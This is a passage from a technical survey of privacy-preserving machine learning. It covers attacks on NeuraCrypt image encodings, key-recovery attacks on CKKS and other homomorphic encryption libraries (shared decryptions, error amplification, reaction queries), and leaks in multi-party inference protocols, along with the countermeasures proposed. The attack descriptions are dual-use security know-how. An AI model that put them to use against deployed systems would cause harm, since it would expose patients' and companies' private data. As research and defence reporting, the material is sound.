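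The encoded X-rays were about as useful for training as the originals. The team trained the same small vision transformer on each and averaged the ROC AUC over five diagnoses. With data from one hospital, encoded and readable images both scored 0.80. With data from another, encoded images scored 0.79 and readable ones 0.77. When the two hospitals pooled their images but used separate keys, the score was 0.82, the same as for pooled readable images.

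The privacy argument starts from an ideal encoder, which uses a secret random table to replace every possible X-ray with another that has the same diagnosis. An attacker who sees the replacement learns only the diagnosis. Nobody can build this table, because it would require a list of all possible X-rays with their correct diagnoses. Yala and colleagues therefore offered the random network as an approximation, and stated that the ideal encoder's guarantee does not extend to it.

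The NeuraCrypt paper proves that applying one secret encoder after another never reduces privacy, which is why the scheme uses a deep network. Having more possible encoders can reduce privacy, however, so the number of possible keys is as poor a guide here as it was for scrambled pixels. *PEOPL* (2023), a later paper on publishing encoded datasets, gives an example with four images, two positive and two negative. If there are four possible encoders, each of which either leaves the images unchanged or swaps only images with the same label, the attacker can't tell which one the owner used, an uncertainty of 2 bits. Adding a fifth encoder that exchanges the positive pair with the negative pair lowers the average uncertainty to $2\times\tfrac45=1.6$ bits, because the labels reveal the choice whenever the owner picks that encoder.

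The team also tested two attacks. In one, the attacker adjusts a copy of the encoder until its outputs have the same overall statistics as the published encodings. Against a simple linear encoder, the error was 0.43 times that of always guessing the average encoding. Against NeuraCrypt, it was 4.44 times that baseline, so the attack did worse than guessing the average. In the other, the attacker tries to transfer a classifier for oedema (fluid in the lungs) to the encoded images. The classifier scored 0.86 on the linear encoding and 0.52 on NeuraCrypt, which is close to random guessing.

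### Turning a weak signal into a perfect match

*NeuraCrypt is not private* (Carlini, Garg and colleagues, 2021) solves a challenge in which the attacker receives a set of original X-rays and their encodings in random order, and must match each encoding to its original. The attacker already has every image, so the attack does not reconstruct any.

The attack begins with single patches. The attackers generated many random encoders of their own and trained a pair of networks to predict whether an encoded patch could have come from a given original patch. The networks' only inputs are summary statistics, such as the average and the spread of the values. Any random encoder preserves some of this information, so the networks also work on the hospital's secret encoder, though not very reliably.

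To compare a whole original with a whole encoding, the attackers look for the best way to pair the 256 patches of one with the 256 patches of the other, then average the similarity over the pairs. This test is much more reliable. But each encoding has only one correct original among thousands, so even a test that is wrong 1 percent of the time would produce about a hundred false candidates per encoding in a set of 10,000. Matching originals to encodings this way was right for only about 2 percent of them.

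That is still far better than chance, and the attackers could build on it because of a flaw in NeuraCrypt's shuffling. The encoder marks each position the same way in every image, so two encoded patches from the same position slightly resemble each other, whatever they show. The attackers used this resemblance to put the patches of every encoding in the same order as those of one reference image. They then needed one more rearrangement, the same for all images, to return the patches to their true positions. The few correct matches were enough to find it because the errors from the wrong matches largely cancelled out.

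With the patches in place, the attackers could compare each original patch with its counterpart instead of searching for the best pairing. This improved the matching, which in turn improved the alignment, and so on:

| Stage | Correct |
|---|---|
| Judging whether two patches belong together | 70–80% |
| Judging whether two images belong together | 95–98% |
| Matching the whole set, patches still shuffled | about 2% |
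| Matching after restoring the patch order | about 50% |
| Matching after further rounds | 100% |

The percentages in the first two rows come from yes-or-no questions, for which guessing gives 50 percent. The other rows give the percentage of images in a whole set that were assigned correctly, and a random assignment gets one image right on average.

Carlini and colleagues developed the method on ImageNet before the challenge appeared, then applied it to the challenge. It matched all 14,643 chest X-rays correctly in under six hours on one machine, with encoders of two depths. It also matched all 10,000 ImageNet pictures correctly, even with a 15-layer encoder.

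The attacker can then use the matched pairs to recover the key, by training a copy of the network until it reproduces the encodings. Each pair supplies about half a million known numbers, so about 60 correct pairs are in principle enough to determine the whole network. Yala and colleagues had assumed that anyone who learned the encoder could easily invert it and recover the hospital's images. An attacker with the key could therefore reconstruct scans they had never seen, if the hospital encoded them with the same network. The published results do not include such a reconstruction.

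### The dispute over a realistic attacker

The attackers showed the NeuraCrypt team a draft and printed the team's reply in full. The team conceded that the current version of NeuraCrypt is insecure in the matching challenge, and blamed the ReLU step. But it argued that an attacker who already has all the X-rays has no reason to attack. In the intended use, the attacker has only the encodings and some public X-rays from elsewhere. A second challenge, in which the attacker must imitate the secret encoder, tests this case, and the team emphasised that it "remains unsolved".

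Carlini and colleagues answered that cryptographers have long required a cipher to resist an attacker who knows the original messages, or even chooses them, and only has to tell which one was encrypted. A patient could also get an original by having an X-ray taken and asking for a copy. To show that the second challenge is too easy to pass, they described an absurd scheme that publishes each unencrypted image next to a random code. The scheme passes because nobody can predict the codes for new images, so nobody can imitate the encoder.

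The NeuraCrypt team replied that recovering the raw images would also count as a solution, which would disqualify the absurd scheme. The attackers said that this change could repair the challenge, but that the challenge would still assume too weak an attacker.

The matching attack does not show that a stranger can recover X-rays from a published archive, and its authors admit that they cannot attack encodings without any known originals. They say a small number would be enough, but in their tests the attacker had every original. A patient who has one X-ray and doesn't know which of 10,000 encodings is theirs is in a much weaker position. But the privacy analysis by Yala and colleagues had assumed a far stronger attacker than the one in the matching challenge, with unlimited computing power and knowledge of all possible images and their labels.

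### What no useful encoding can hide

Both schemes were designed in the hope that encoded data can be useful for training and still reveal nothing that matters. In their InstaHide paper, Carlini and colleagues proved two limits on this hope. One is that an attacker can find two datasets, differing in a single example, whose encodings it can tell apart slightly better than by guessing. The theorem assumes that there is a learner with 51 percent accuracy, that the possible labelling rules include some rule, its exact opposite and at least one other, and that the encoder knows the rule only through the data.

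The proof considers an archive that follows either a certain rule or its opposite. An attacker can tell which by training a model on the encoded archive and testing it on the attacker's own examples, so the encodings of the two possible archives must differ. The proof then turns one archive into the other by replacing one example at a time with another that has the same label, which takes about $3n$ steps for $n$ examples. The differences between neighbouring steps must add up to the total difference, so at least one step accounts for about $1/(3n)$ of it. For 10,000 scans, this guarantees the attacker a success rate only a few thousandths of a percentage point better than a coin toss.

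The other theorem gives the attacker a much larger advantage but needs stronger assumptions. It assumes that the owner encodes images separately from their labels, and that there are many independent yes-or-no questions about the images, each with the answer "yes" for half of them. A model trained on encodings must also answer each question about a new encoding better than chance. The attacker trains one model per question and compares the models' answers about an encoding with the known answers for a candidate image. If the models are wrong 10 percent of the time and there are enough questions, the attacker can tell in nearly 90 percent of cases which of two random images was encoded. Medical findings are seldom independent or evenly split, so real scans fit these assumptions only loosely.

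A variant of this result covers encoders built for a single classification task. An encoder that replaces each scan with its correct diagnosis hides everything else, but its owner must already be able to diagnose perfectly. More generally, Carlini and colleagues show that if the encodings of all healthy scans look alike and a model can still learn from them, anyone with access to the encoder can extract an almost perfect classifier. These results do not rule out an encoding that prevents reconstruction.

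The attacker in the fingerprint argument has to encode images to train its models, and if the encoding uses a secret key, it can't do this without the key. The original theorems did not allow for keys, but the NeuraCrypt paper by Carlini and colleagues covers encoders that use them. If the attacker can have images of its choice encoded under the hospital's key, the old attacks work again. Otherwise, perfect protection is possible in principle, and the ideal encoder of Yala and colleagues achieves it. With this encoder, even an attacker who sees the encodings of all other images can only guess which of two images with the same label a given encoding came from.

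But building the ideal encoder is at least as hard as solving the diagnostic problem. To show this, Carlini and colleagues take one healthy and one diseased X-ray and encode each under many different keys. The ideal encoder replaces an X-ray with a random one of the same diagnosis, so this produces a large labelled training set from two examples. A learner that does better than chance on this set can then diagnose any X-ray almost perfectly, by encoding it many times and taking a majority vote of the predictions.

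The NeuraCrypt team had said that calling neural encoders "fundamentally broken" would require a proof of impossibility, and the attackers replied that this theorem is one. The theorem proves somewhat less, because it applies only to encoders whose outputs are images with the correct diagnosis, while NeuraCrypt's outputs are lists of numbers that no doctor could read. It shows that the ideal cannot justify NeuraCrypt, but it does not rule out some other keyed encoder with a weaker guarantee.

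### Proofs and failed attacks in later schemes

The NeuraCrypt group's next scheme, *Syfer* (Yala, Quach and colleagues, 2022), alternates random layers, which serve as the key, with layers trained to defeat a simulated attacker. The group writes that random networks in general do not give strong privacy on real images. The researchers measure privacy by the number of guesses an attacker needs to find one correct pair among 10,000 original and 10,000 encoded X-rays. This attacker has all the originals, as in the matching challenge that the group had called unrealistic a year earlier.

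| Scheme | Guesses needed | ROC AUC for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| InstaHide | 1 | not stated |
| Dauntless | 1 | not stated |
| DP-Image | 1,379 | 0.53 |
| Syfer | 8,411 | 0.78 |
| No protection, same network | – | 0.84 |

Blind guessing would take about 10,000 attempts, so Syfer comes close to the maximum. But the figure describes one family of trained attackers, and a better one might need far fewer guesses. The evidence for Syfer's privacy is therefore that attacks have failed, and it loses more accuracy than NeuraCrypt did. Dauntless, which also encodes images with random networks, has a proof, but it assumes that the data follow a Gaussian distribution (a multidimensional bell curve). X-rays don't follow one, and the trained attacker found a correct pair on its first guess against Dauntless.

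A proof can also cover encoders that people actually use. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, calculate a minimum for the mean squared error of any reconstruction, even by an attacker who knows the encoder and the distribution of the images. For an encoder that adds random noise to its output, the bound is

$$\text{MSE}\;\ge\;\frac1d\,\mathrm{Tr}\big((\bar I+S)^{-1}\big),$$

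where $d$ is the number of pixels. The matrix $\bar I$ describes how strongly the output responds to changes in the image, relative to the noise, and $S$ describes how much the attacker knows about such images beforehand. $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

An earlier bound by Maeng and others used only the encoder's total response. Suppose an image has two features, the encoder passes them on with strengths 100 and 1, and the attacker has no prior knowledge. The earlier bound is $2/(100+1)\approx0.02$. The new bound is $\tfrac12(\tfrac1{100}+\tfrac11)\approx0.5$, because it accounts for the encoder nearly erasing one of the features. A version for encoders without noise gives a useful minimum only if the encoder discards the same directions of variation for every image.

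The bound holds only for images with a little added noise, and it covers only the average error over many images. For real photographs, Hwang and colleagues have to estimate $S$ with a generative model. A reconstructed face can be recognisable despite a large squared error, so they extend the method to measures closer to human judgment. They tested it only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They say most encoding schemes still have no such analysis and are considered secure because they survived the attacks their designers tried.

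*Decoy* (November 2026) is supported by both a proof and failed attacks. It protects the values that a model learns to predict from time series, such as a company's confidential sales figures, by reshaping them, rotating them by a secret amount and removing information about their overall size. The proof sets a minimum reconstruction error even if the service provider knows how the values are distributed, but it assumes an ideal encoding with Gaussian output. The evidence for the practical versions is that attacks failed. On four public datasets, attacks on earlier schemes had up to 95 percent less error on average than always guessing the midpoint of the known range. Against *Decoy*, no tested attacker who knew only that range did better than the midpoint guess.

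## How CKKS homomorphic encryption can expose its key

Unlike most instance encodings, the homomorphic scheme CKKS comes with a proof that ties its security to a well-studied mathematical problem. Since 2021, researchers have repeatedly recovered CKKS keys without refuting the proof, because it covers only attackers who see nothing but ciphertexts and public keys. In practice, key holders decrypt results and then publish them, pass them on or react to them, any of which can reveal the key.

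### Why a CKKS result contains an error

A CKKS ciphertext is a pair $(a,b)$, and the holder of the secret key $s$ decrypts it by computing

$$b-as=m+e \pmod q .$$

Here $m$ is the message, $q$ is a large public number, and "mod $q$" means taking the remainder after division by $q$. The term $e$ is a small random error added during encryption. In a real system, all these symbols except $q$ are polynomials with $N$ coefficients, where $N$ is typically between 4,096 and 65,536. The coefficients of $s$ are usually −1, 0 or 1.

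The error protects the key, because without it anyone who knew a single message could subtract that message from $b$ and solve for $s$. The error forces the attacker to solve a large system of equations that are all slightly wrong. This problem is called learning with errors (LWE), or Ring-LWE when the unknowns form a polynomial.

In an example with single numbers, let $q=101$, $s=5$ and $a=37$. Then $as=185$, which is 84 modulo 101. To encrypt the message 10 with an error of 2, the sender publishes $b=84+10+2=96$. Someone who knows the message can subtract it to get $37s+e=86$ modulo 101. If the error lies between −3 and 3, seven values of $s$ are possible. An attacker could try all seven, but with 4,096 coefficients there are $7^{4096}$ combinations of errors.

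Exact homomorphic schemes remove the error after decryption. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) explains that the sender multiplies the message by a factor $B$ more than twice as large as the error, and the recipient rounds to the nearest multiple of $B$. With $B=10$, a message of 7 is encrypted as 70. An error of 2 changes this to 72, which the recipient rounds to 70 and divides by 10 to recover 7. But every computation on ciphertexts enlarges the error, so a long computation needs either a very large $B$ or frequent bootstrapping, a slow operation that shrinks the error.

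CKKS avoids much of this overhead by leaving the error in place, so the user receives $m+e$ instead of $m$. The difference rarely matters because measurements and model weights are already approximate, and the error is a tiny one in the last digits.

### What a shared result gives away

Li and Micciancio noticed that this inaccuracy is the same error that protects the key. An observer who has both the ciphertext and the decrypted result can subtract one from the other:

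$$b-(m+e)=as \pmod q .$$

The equation no longer contains an error. In the example, the observer computes $96-12=84$ and solves $37s=84$ modulo 101, which has only one solution, $s=5$. With polynomials, one result gives $N$ exact equations for the $N$ unknown coefficients of the key. If $a$ has an inverse, these equations determine the whole key. Otherwise, the observer needs a few more results. The output of a long encrypted computation satisfies the same relation, so the observer can use it just as well as a freshly encrypted message.

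Li and Micciancio tested the attack on five open-source libraries: HEAAN (from the designers of CKKS), its variant RNS-HEAAN, Microsoft's SEAL, IBM's HElib, and PALISADE. They computed the mean and variance of a large dataset and polynomial approximations of the exponential and logistic functions, all of which are common computations in machine learning. Many classifiers use the logistic function to turn a score into a probability. All five libraries were vulnerable, although they had implemented CKKS correctly. Recovering the key took only seconds, even at high security settings.

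The attack matters most where several parties share results. Li and Micciancio describe hospitals that encrypt their records under a common public key and upload them to a cloud service. An investigator asks for a statistic, the service computes it on the encrypted records, and a third party with the secret key decrypts the answer. Even if the service checks that the statistic reveals nothing about individual patients, an investigator who also sees the encrypted result could work out the key and read every hospital's records.

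A hospital that keeps its decrypted results to itself, as the CKKS system for image gradients requires, is not exposed to this attack.

### A stricter definition of security

CKKS satisfies indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack (IND-CPA), the usual standard for public-key encryption. IND-CPA uses the same two-message game as functional encryption, but without restricted keys. Li and Micciancio argued that this standard is too weak for approximate schemes and proposed IND-CPA-D, where the D stands for decryption.

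In the new game, the attacker submits any number of message pairs. The system secretly chooses at the start whether to encrypt the first message of every pair or the second. The attacker can also have it compute any supported function on the ciphertexts. For each ciphertext, the system records what the result should be under either choice. The attacker may ask it to decrypt a ciphertext only if the two recorded results are equal. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can identify the system's choice appreciably better than by guessing.

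The attacker remains honest-but-curious, since it can obtain decryptions only of ciphertexts that the system produced correctly. This restriction is supposed to make the decryptions useless, because the attacker knows the messages and the function and can calculate the correct result itself. An exact scheme's decryption gives it no new information, but a CKKS decryption also reveals the error.

Changing the key regularly is not a general remedy. Li and Micciancio proved that for every number $k$, some approximate schemes withstand $k$ decryptions but fail completely after one more.

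### Hiding the error under more noise

Most libraries responded to the attack quickly. Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues report in *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) that SEAL added a warning not to share decrypted results. HElib, HEAAN and OpenFHE, the successor to PALISADE, add random noise to each result before releasing it, a technique called noise flooding. Lattigo, another open-source library, rounds the result instead.

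With flooding, the observer's subtraction gives $as$ plus the new noise, which is again an LWE problem, and its difficulty depends on the amount of noise. In 2022, Li, Micciancio and colleagues proved in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy* that enough Gaussian noise makes CKKS secure under the new definition, with a loss of at most 8 bits of security. The noise must be large compared with the greatest error that the computation could produce on any input.

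The added noise reduces precision, because each additional bit of noise hides another binary digit of the result. Li and colleagues calculated that the usual 128-bit security level requires about 75 bits of noise. They reduced this to about 45 bits by using a more lenient measure of security, under which every attack must either take about $2^{128}$ steps relative to its advantage or have an advantage of at most $2^{-64}$, however long it runs. They also showed that an attacker can win the IND-CPA-D game if the noise is substantially less than their proof requires.

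Li and colleagues found that a scheme fails their security definition if it saves precision by measuring the error in each ciphertext and adding only as much noise as that error needs. The measured error depends on the key, so the amount of noise can reveal information about the key. Li and colleagues recovered complete keys this way only from schemes they had constructed for the purpose, and Alexandru and colleagues consider the leak small in practice.

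Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues report in *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures* (2025) that adding enough noise to provably protect the key leaves CKKS with only 8 or 16 bits of precision at reasonable parameter sizes. Sixteen bits correspond to almost five decimal digits, which is enough for many classifiers, but 8 bits give only 256 distinct values. The noise protects only the key and does not change what a correct class score reveals about the patient.

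### Noise set for the average case

To lose less precision, some libraries based the noise on the error expected for a typical computation. In 2024, Guo, Nabokov and colleagues showed in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* that an attacker can choose a computation far from typical.

Suppose the server adds up $t$ ciphertexts. If their errors are independent, positive and negative ones partly cancel, and the total grows only with $\sqrt t$. But if the server adds the same ciphertext to itself $t$ times, nothing cancels, and the error grows with $t$. For 100 ciphertexts, the estimate is 10 times the original error while the true value is 100 times. The decrypted result then contains $te$ plus flooding noise that is far too small to hide it. Dividing by $t$ leaves

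$$e+\frac{e_{\text{flood}}}{t}.$$

If the flooding noise grows only with $\sqrt t$, the last term shrinks towards zero as $t$ increases. Rounding then gives the exact error, which reveals the key as before. Multiplying the flooding noise by a larger constant barely helps, because doubling a ciphertext takes only one addition. Flooding noise set for the worst case grows as fast as $te$ and continues to hide it.

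Guo and colleagues demonstrated this on OpenFHE with $N=16{,}384$ and a sum equivalent to $2^{57}$ copies. One shared decryption was enough to recover the key in all 100 trials. Preparing the ciphertext took about 2.7 seconds, and recovering the key took up to a minute. The errors became so large that the team had to build OpenFHE with 128-bit arithmetic instead of the default 64-bit, so an ordinary installation would not have supported this calculation.

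In a second scenario, the key holder expected only a few additions and tested the noise on a sum of 15 ciphertexts, but the attacker had the server compute the equivalent of a sum of $2^{45}$ ciphertexts. The attacker could again recover the key from one result. HElib's standard settings withstood this kind of attack because the library keeps a worst-case bound for each ciphertext. However, its documentation suggests a function for replacing that bound with a smaller value found by experiment, and Guo and colleagues warn that this could make the attack possible.

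Guo and colleagues also examined an idea from Li and Micciancio's original paper, which is to derive the flooding noise from the ciphertext itself. Repeated requests for the same ciphertext then return the same answer, so the attacker cannot average the noise away. However, they found that the attacker can average answers for related ciphertexts just as well. Against HElib, this attack would take millions of decryptions, so they consider its key safe in practice when the noise follows the worst-case bound.

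### Exact schemes can fail too

Li and Micciancio stated that exact schemes were immune because IND-CPA and IND-CPA-D are equivalent for such schemes. The proof assumes that the probability of a wrong decryption is negligible. Two papers from 2024 showed that real libraries do not always meet this assumption.

An exact scheme decrypts incorrectly when the error becomes too large to round away. An attacker who knows the correct answer notices the mistake and learns something about the error. In *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, Cheon, Choe and colleagues applied this to OpenFHE's implementation of BFV, a widely used scheme for whole numbers. They repeatedly added a ciphertext to itself, as in the attack by Guo and colleagues. After 44 doublings, the error had moved into the digits that normally hold the message, so decryption returned the error.

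The library's kind of estimate, based on the assumption that errors are independent, put the probability of a wrong decryption at roughly $2^{-190{,}000{,}000}$. But the errors in this calculation were all the same error, and a wrong result was practically certain.

Cheon and colleagues also attacked TFHE, a scheme that handles small values and refreshes the ciphertext after each operation. The attacker waits for rare failures and compares them, since each is slightly more likely for some keys than others. In a simulation using the default settings of the TFHE-rs library, 256 failures were enough to recover the entire key.

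Collecting those failures would be very slow. The library's stated failure rate is at most $2^{-40}$, so at about 10 milliseconds per operation, a single processor thread would take about 300 years to produce one failure. All 256 would take more than 75,000 thread-years. The team calculated an even lower rate, about $2^{-44}$. They carried out the full attack only after changing the settings so that about 1 percent of operations failed. The default version is therefore much safer in practice than OpenFHE's BFV was, although faster hardware would narrow the gap.

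Checri, Sirdey and colleagues broke more libraries in *On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes*. Their attack gradually enlarges the error until decryption first goes wrong, which reveals how large the error was at the start. They recovered complete keys from BFV in SEAL, OpenFHE and Lattigo, from BGV (a close relative of BFV) in SEAL and OpenFHE, and from TFHElib. Most attacks took from a few minutes to a little over an hour on a laptop and needed up to about a million decryptions. The attack failed against BGV in HElib because the library outputs no result once its bound on the error exceeds a limit.

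Getting a million decryptions from a cautious key holder would be hard, but it is easier in threshold encryption, where several parties each hold a share of the key and decrypt together. Every party routinely sees decrypted results, so any of them could try to reconstruct the whole key. Threshold schemes normally add noise to each party's contribution to guard against this. Checri and colleagues conclude that with CKKS, the existing threshold designs are either insecure or need so much noise that the results lose much of their precision.

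### Who decides what the server computes

Alexandru and colleagues rejected the conclusion that OpenFHE was insecure. One of them, Micciancio, had helped discover the original attack, and three of the four had co-written the paper that introduced OpenFHE. They say that Guo and colleagues misused the library by estimating the noise for one computation and then running another.

Part of the dispute is about when two computations count as the same. Guo and colleagues say that in their main experiment they deliberately used the same function for the noise estimate and the attack, changing only the inputs. Alexandru and colleagues treat $x_1+x_2+\dots+x_n$ and $x_1+x_1+\dots+x_1$ as different computations that each need their own noise estimate. Their charge of misuse is easier to accept for the second scenario, where the key holder prepared for 15 additions and the attacker requested trillions.

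They don't deny that both attacks are valid under IND-CPA-D, which lets the attacker choose any function, but they object that this freedom makes the definition impractical. A library would have to prepare for every computation its settings allow, which would make the parameters far too large for ordinary use.

They propose a definition in which the designers first specify an application, meaning the permitted computations and inputs. The library chooses its parameters and noise for that application and guarantees security only within it. A program called a validator can check whether a planned computation complies. Alexandru and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the exact schemes. They say that one of the attacks on BFV bypassed OpenFHE's normal procedure for choosing parameters and used an aggressive set that the library would not have selected.

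The proposal suits a hospital that always runs the same classifier and can determine the noise in advance. But somebody has to enforce the specification, because a ciphertext does not show which computation produced it. If the server or another client can influence the computation, a validator on the hospital's own machine is not enough, and the hospital must either trust the server or obtain a proof of what it computed.

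Bergamaschi and colleagues study the case where such trust is justified. In their model, all parties follow the protocol, the input ciphertexts are fresh and independent, and nobody uses a ciphertext in more than one computation. An attacker later obtains everything that one of the parties saw. Under these conditions the average-case estimate is accurate, and the remaining question is how much each shared result reduces security.

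The lowest level of flooding noise considered equals the error already present and reduces precision by just one bit. At that level, each decryption gives the attacker another noisy equation about the key. The key holder can compensate by adding more noise, changing the key sooner or starting with larger parameters. Losing 10 or 15 bits of security might be acceptable in a system designed for 256.

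With earlier methods, calculating the loss for a toy system with 256 coefficients and 16 decryptions took roughly a week on a supercomputer. Bergamaschi and colleagues derived formulas that give quick estimates for realistic sizes. They deliberately don't recommend a specific noise level, and their estimates apply only if other safeguards, such as proofs of correct computation, force everyone to follow the protocol.

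### A key recovered from accept-or-reject responses

A malicious server can recover a CKKS key without seeing any decrypted results. In *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (October 2026), Bian, Choe and colleagues recovered keys by observing only whether the client accepted each answer.

Suppose a clinic sends encrypted scans to a company and decrypts the scores that come back. The clinic's software checks that every score lies within a plausible range and, if one doesn't, asks the company to repeat the calculation. The company learns from this request that the check failed. A dishonest company can return specially made ciphertexts for which the outcome of the check depends on the secret key, so each reaction reveals up to one bit about the key. Cryptographers have known about such reaction attacks since the 1990s, when Daniel Bleichenbacher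 used one against RSA encryption. Earlier researchers had applied them to exact homomorphic schemes, but not to CKKS.

The number of queries is close to the minimum. If each of the key's coefficients is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, it contains about 1.585 bits of information. A key with 4,096 coefficients therefore contains about 6,490 bits, and an attacker who learns at most one bit at a time needs at least that many answers on average. Bian and colleagues needed about 5 percent more. They ran the attack on the Lattigo library, using one processor thread:

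| Coefficients in the key | Average number of queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 6,832 | 30 seconds |
| 16,384 | 27,313 | 8.4 minutes |
| 65,536 | 109,232 | 142 minutes |

All 160 runs in this series recovered the complete key, and none of the more than three million queries returned a misleading answer. All 515 runs with other kinds of keys also succeeded.

Some systems use sparse keys, in which nearly all coefficients are zero, to speed up bootstrapping. These keys contain less information and are easier to recover. The attack took 338 queries when 32 of 4,096 coefficients were non-zero, and 1,801 queries when 128 of 65,536 were. The queries revealed which coefficients were non-zero. The attacker then calculated their signs from the public key, which took 0.4 seconds for 32 coefficients and about 25 minutes for 128.

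The times come from a simulated client that answered immediately. A clinic that sent 100 scans a day and never repeated a request would take more than two months to answer 6,832 queries and four days to answer 338. Automatic retries would make this much faster.

The attack works only if the client decrypts whatever the server sends, checks whether the values are in range, and then behaves in a way that lets the server infer the result of the check. The server also needs certain public keys for rearranging encrypted data, which clients commonly release when the server must perform bootstrapping. A simpler system may not release enough of these keys. The cloud in *PRICE*, for example, computes only a single linear layer, so it might not be vulnerable, depending on which keys its gateway provides. Bian and colleagues experimented only with their own keys and synthetic data, and did not survey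 how many systems in use meet all the conditions.

IND-CPA-D does not cover this attack, because it allows decryption only of ciphertexts that the system produced honestly. The noise that Li and colleagues proved sufficient doesn't prevent the attack either, because hiding the outcome of the range check would take so much noise that the client would also reject honest results.

Bian and colleagues mainly recommend that the client respond the same way whether or not a result passes the check, and handle failures internally. The server then learns nothing from the response. If that is impossible, the client can limit rejections per key and watch for unusual numbers of them. The limit would have to be low for sparse keys, because 338 queries were enough for the attack in one test. Filters for repeated or similar ciphertexts don't help, because the attack's queries look unrelated. But the queries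 cause many rejections, which a clinic that normally sees almost none should notice.

A more thorough defence is to require a cryptographic proof that the server ran the agreed computation. This would exclude the malicious ciphertexts and provide the enforcement that the application-aware definition lacks, but such proofs still slow the system down substantially. Bian and colleagues notified the maintainers of the affected libraries and shared their code with them privately before publishing it.

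### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

The attacks described so far do not solve Ring-LWE, the mathematical problem on which the security of CKKS rests. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of Ring-LWE, and of the related Module-LWE, much faster than researchers had thought possible. Both problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. These lattices have an additional algebraic structure that makes encryption more efficient, and the algorithm exploits it.

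The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reviewed the result before its release. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as roughly $n^{\log n}$ for the simplest cases, where $n$ is the degree of the polynomials. This quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, but far more slowly than the exponential time designers had relied on.

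The improvement takes effect only at enormous sizes. For the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American encryption and signature standards, the algorithm would need far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Older attacks on these standards need much less computation but are still far out of reach. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, a guide from the security firm Trail of Bits, Ryan (2026) also finds no practical attack and advises users of the standards to change nothing for now.

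CKKS normally uses polynomials from the same family, whose degree is a power of two. CIRG's estimates of the computation needed for an attack cover only the two standards, not homomorphic encryption. Anthropic reported no faster attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no faster quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure. CIRG expects researchers to improve the algorithm in the near future, but considers it an open question whether this will make any system in practical use easier to break.

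## Secure inference protocols with a flawed proof or a dishonest client

Homomorphic encryption works well for the weighted sums in a neural network but poorly for the steps between them. Chen and Fan (2022) note in *SEEK* that schemes such as CKKS cannot run networks of more than three or four layers without slow bootstrapping. Many systems for deeper networks therefore use homomorphic encryption for the weighted sums and secure multi-party computation (MPC) for the rest. The server keeps its model and the client keeps its data, but the two exchange messages at every layer. In some MPC protocols, these messages leak private data even to a party that follows the rules, because the designers made a mistake in their security argument. Other protocols have sound proofs, but a cheating client can use them to copy the server's model.

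### A network computed on shares

Take a tiny network that computes

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-15)+9,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The server knows the network and the client knows the input, $x=4$. All arithmetic is modulo 100, and the numbers from 50 to 99 stand for −50 to −1.

The client encrypts 4 under its own key and sends the ciphertext to the server, which computes an encryption of $2\cdot4-15=-7$, or 93 modulo 100. If the server returned this, the client could decrypt it and learn something about the weights. So the server first subtracts a random number, say 41, and the client decrypts the result to get 52. The client's 52 and the server's 41 are their shares of the hidden value, 93, which is the sum of the two.

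For the ReLU step, the parties often use a garbled circuit, a scrambled logic circuit that one party can evaluate without seeing the values inside. The circuit takes both shares as input and produces new shares of the result. The result is 0 because −7 is negative. The new shares might be 36 for the client and 64 for the server. The client encrypts 36 and sends it to the server, which adds 64 under encryption, multiplies by 3 and adds 9. At the end, the server sends its share of the output to the client, and the client obtains 9.

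### What a simulation proof promises

To prove that such a protocol is private, cryptographers construct a simulator, a program that is given only one party's input and output and must generate all the messages that party would receive. If nobody can efficiently distinguish the generated messages from real ones, the real messages reveal nothing new to the party, since it could have generated indistinguishable ones itself.

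In the example, the client receives 52, which is a hidden value minus a random number. A simulator that doesn't know the weights can produce exactly the same distribution by picking a number from 0 to 99 at random.

If a party may be malicious, the simulator must also handle whatever that party sends. A protocol proven secure in this way lets a cheating party achieve no more than it could by choosing a different input or quitting. A proof that assumes honest-but-curious parties does not guarantee this.

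### Helpers that learned too much

ReLU is slow to compute on shares, and some designers speed it up by adding a third party that has no data of its own and should learn nothing. SCSDF, a three-party framework from 2020, works this way. Its designers reported up to 11.8 times less computation and up to 4.8 times less communication than SecureNN, an earlier three-party system. They claimed that SCSDF was secure against any one of the three parties, whether honest-but-curious or malicious.

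Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy Leakage in Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Inference*, showed that the claim was false. The flaw is in the subprotocol that tests whether a hidden number is negative, on which SCSDF's versions of ReLU and other functions depend. The helper always learns the number's sign while assisting with this test, even if it follows the protocol. A simulator for the helper has no input to work from, so it would have to guess each sign. It would be right half the time for one number, but would guess 784 independent, evenly split signs correctly with a probability of only $2^{-784}$.

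A network tests the signs of many numbers, and each sign reveals one bit. Wei and colleagues tried the attack on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and portraits from the Chicago Face Database, using both ReLU and the sigmoid function. They report that every experiment disclosed the data owner's original private data. One likely reason is that images keep their layout in the first layers of many networks, so a map of positive and negative values can show the outline of a digit or a face. The signs don't directly give the exact brightness of each pixel, so "original" probably means recognisable rather than identical.

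The team also demonstrated countermeasures, which appear to need only one more multiplication and one more exchange of messages.

*Bicoptor*, a later three-party design by Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), includes a safeguard against this leak. Before the sign test, the two parties that hold the shares secretly decide at random whether to negate the hidden number. The helper finds the sign of the result, which is equally likely to match the hidden number's sign or be its opposite, and the two parties correct it afterwards.

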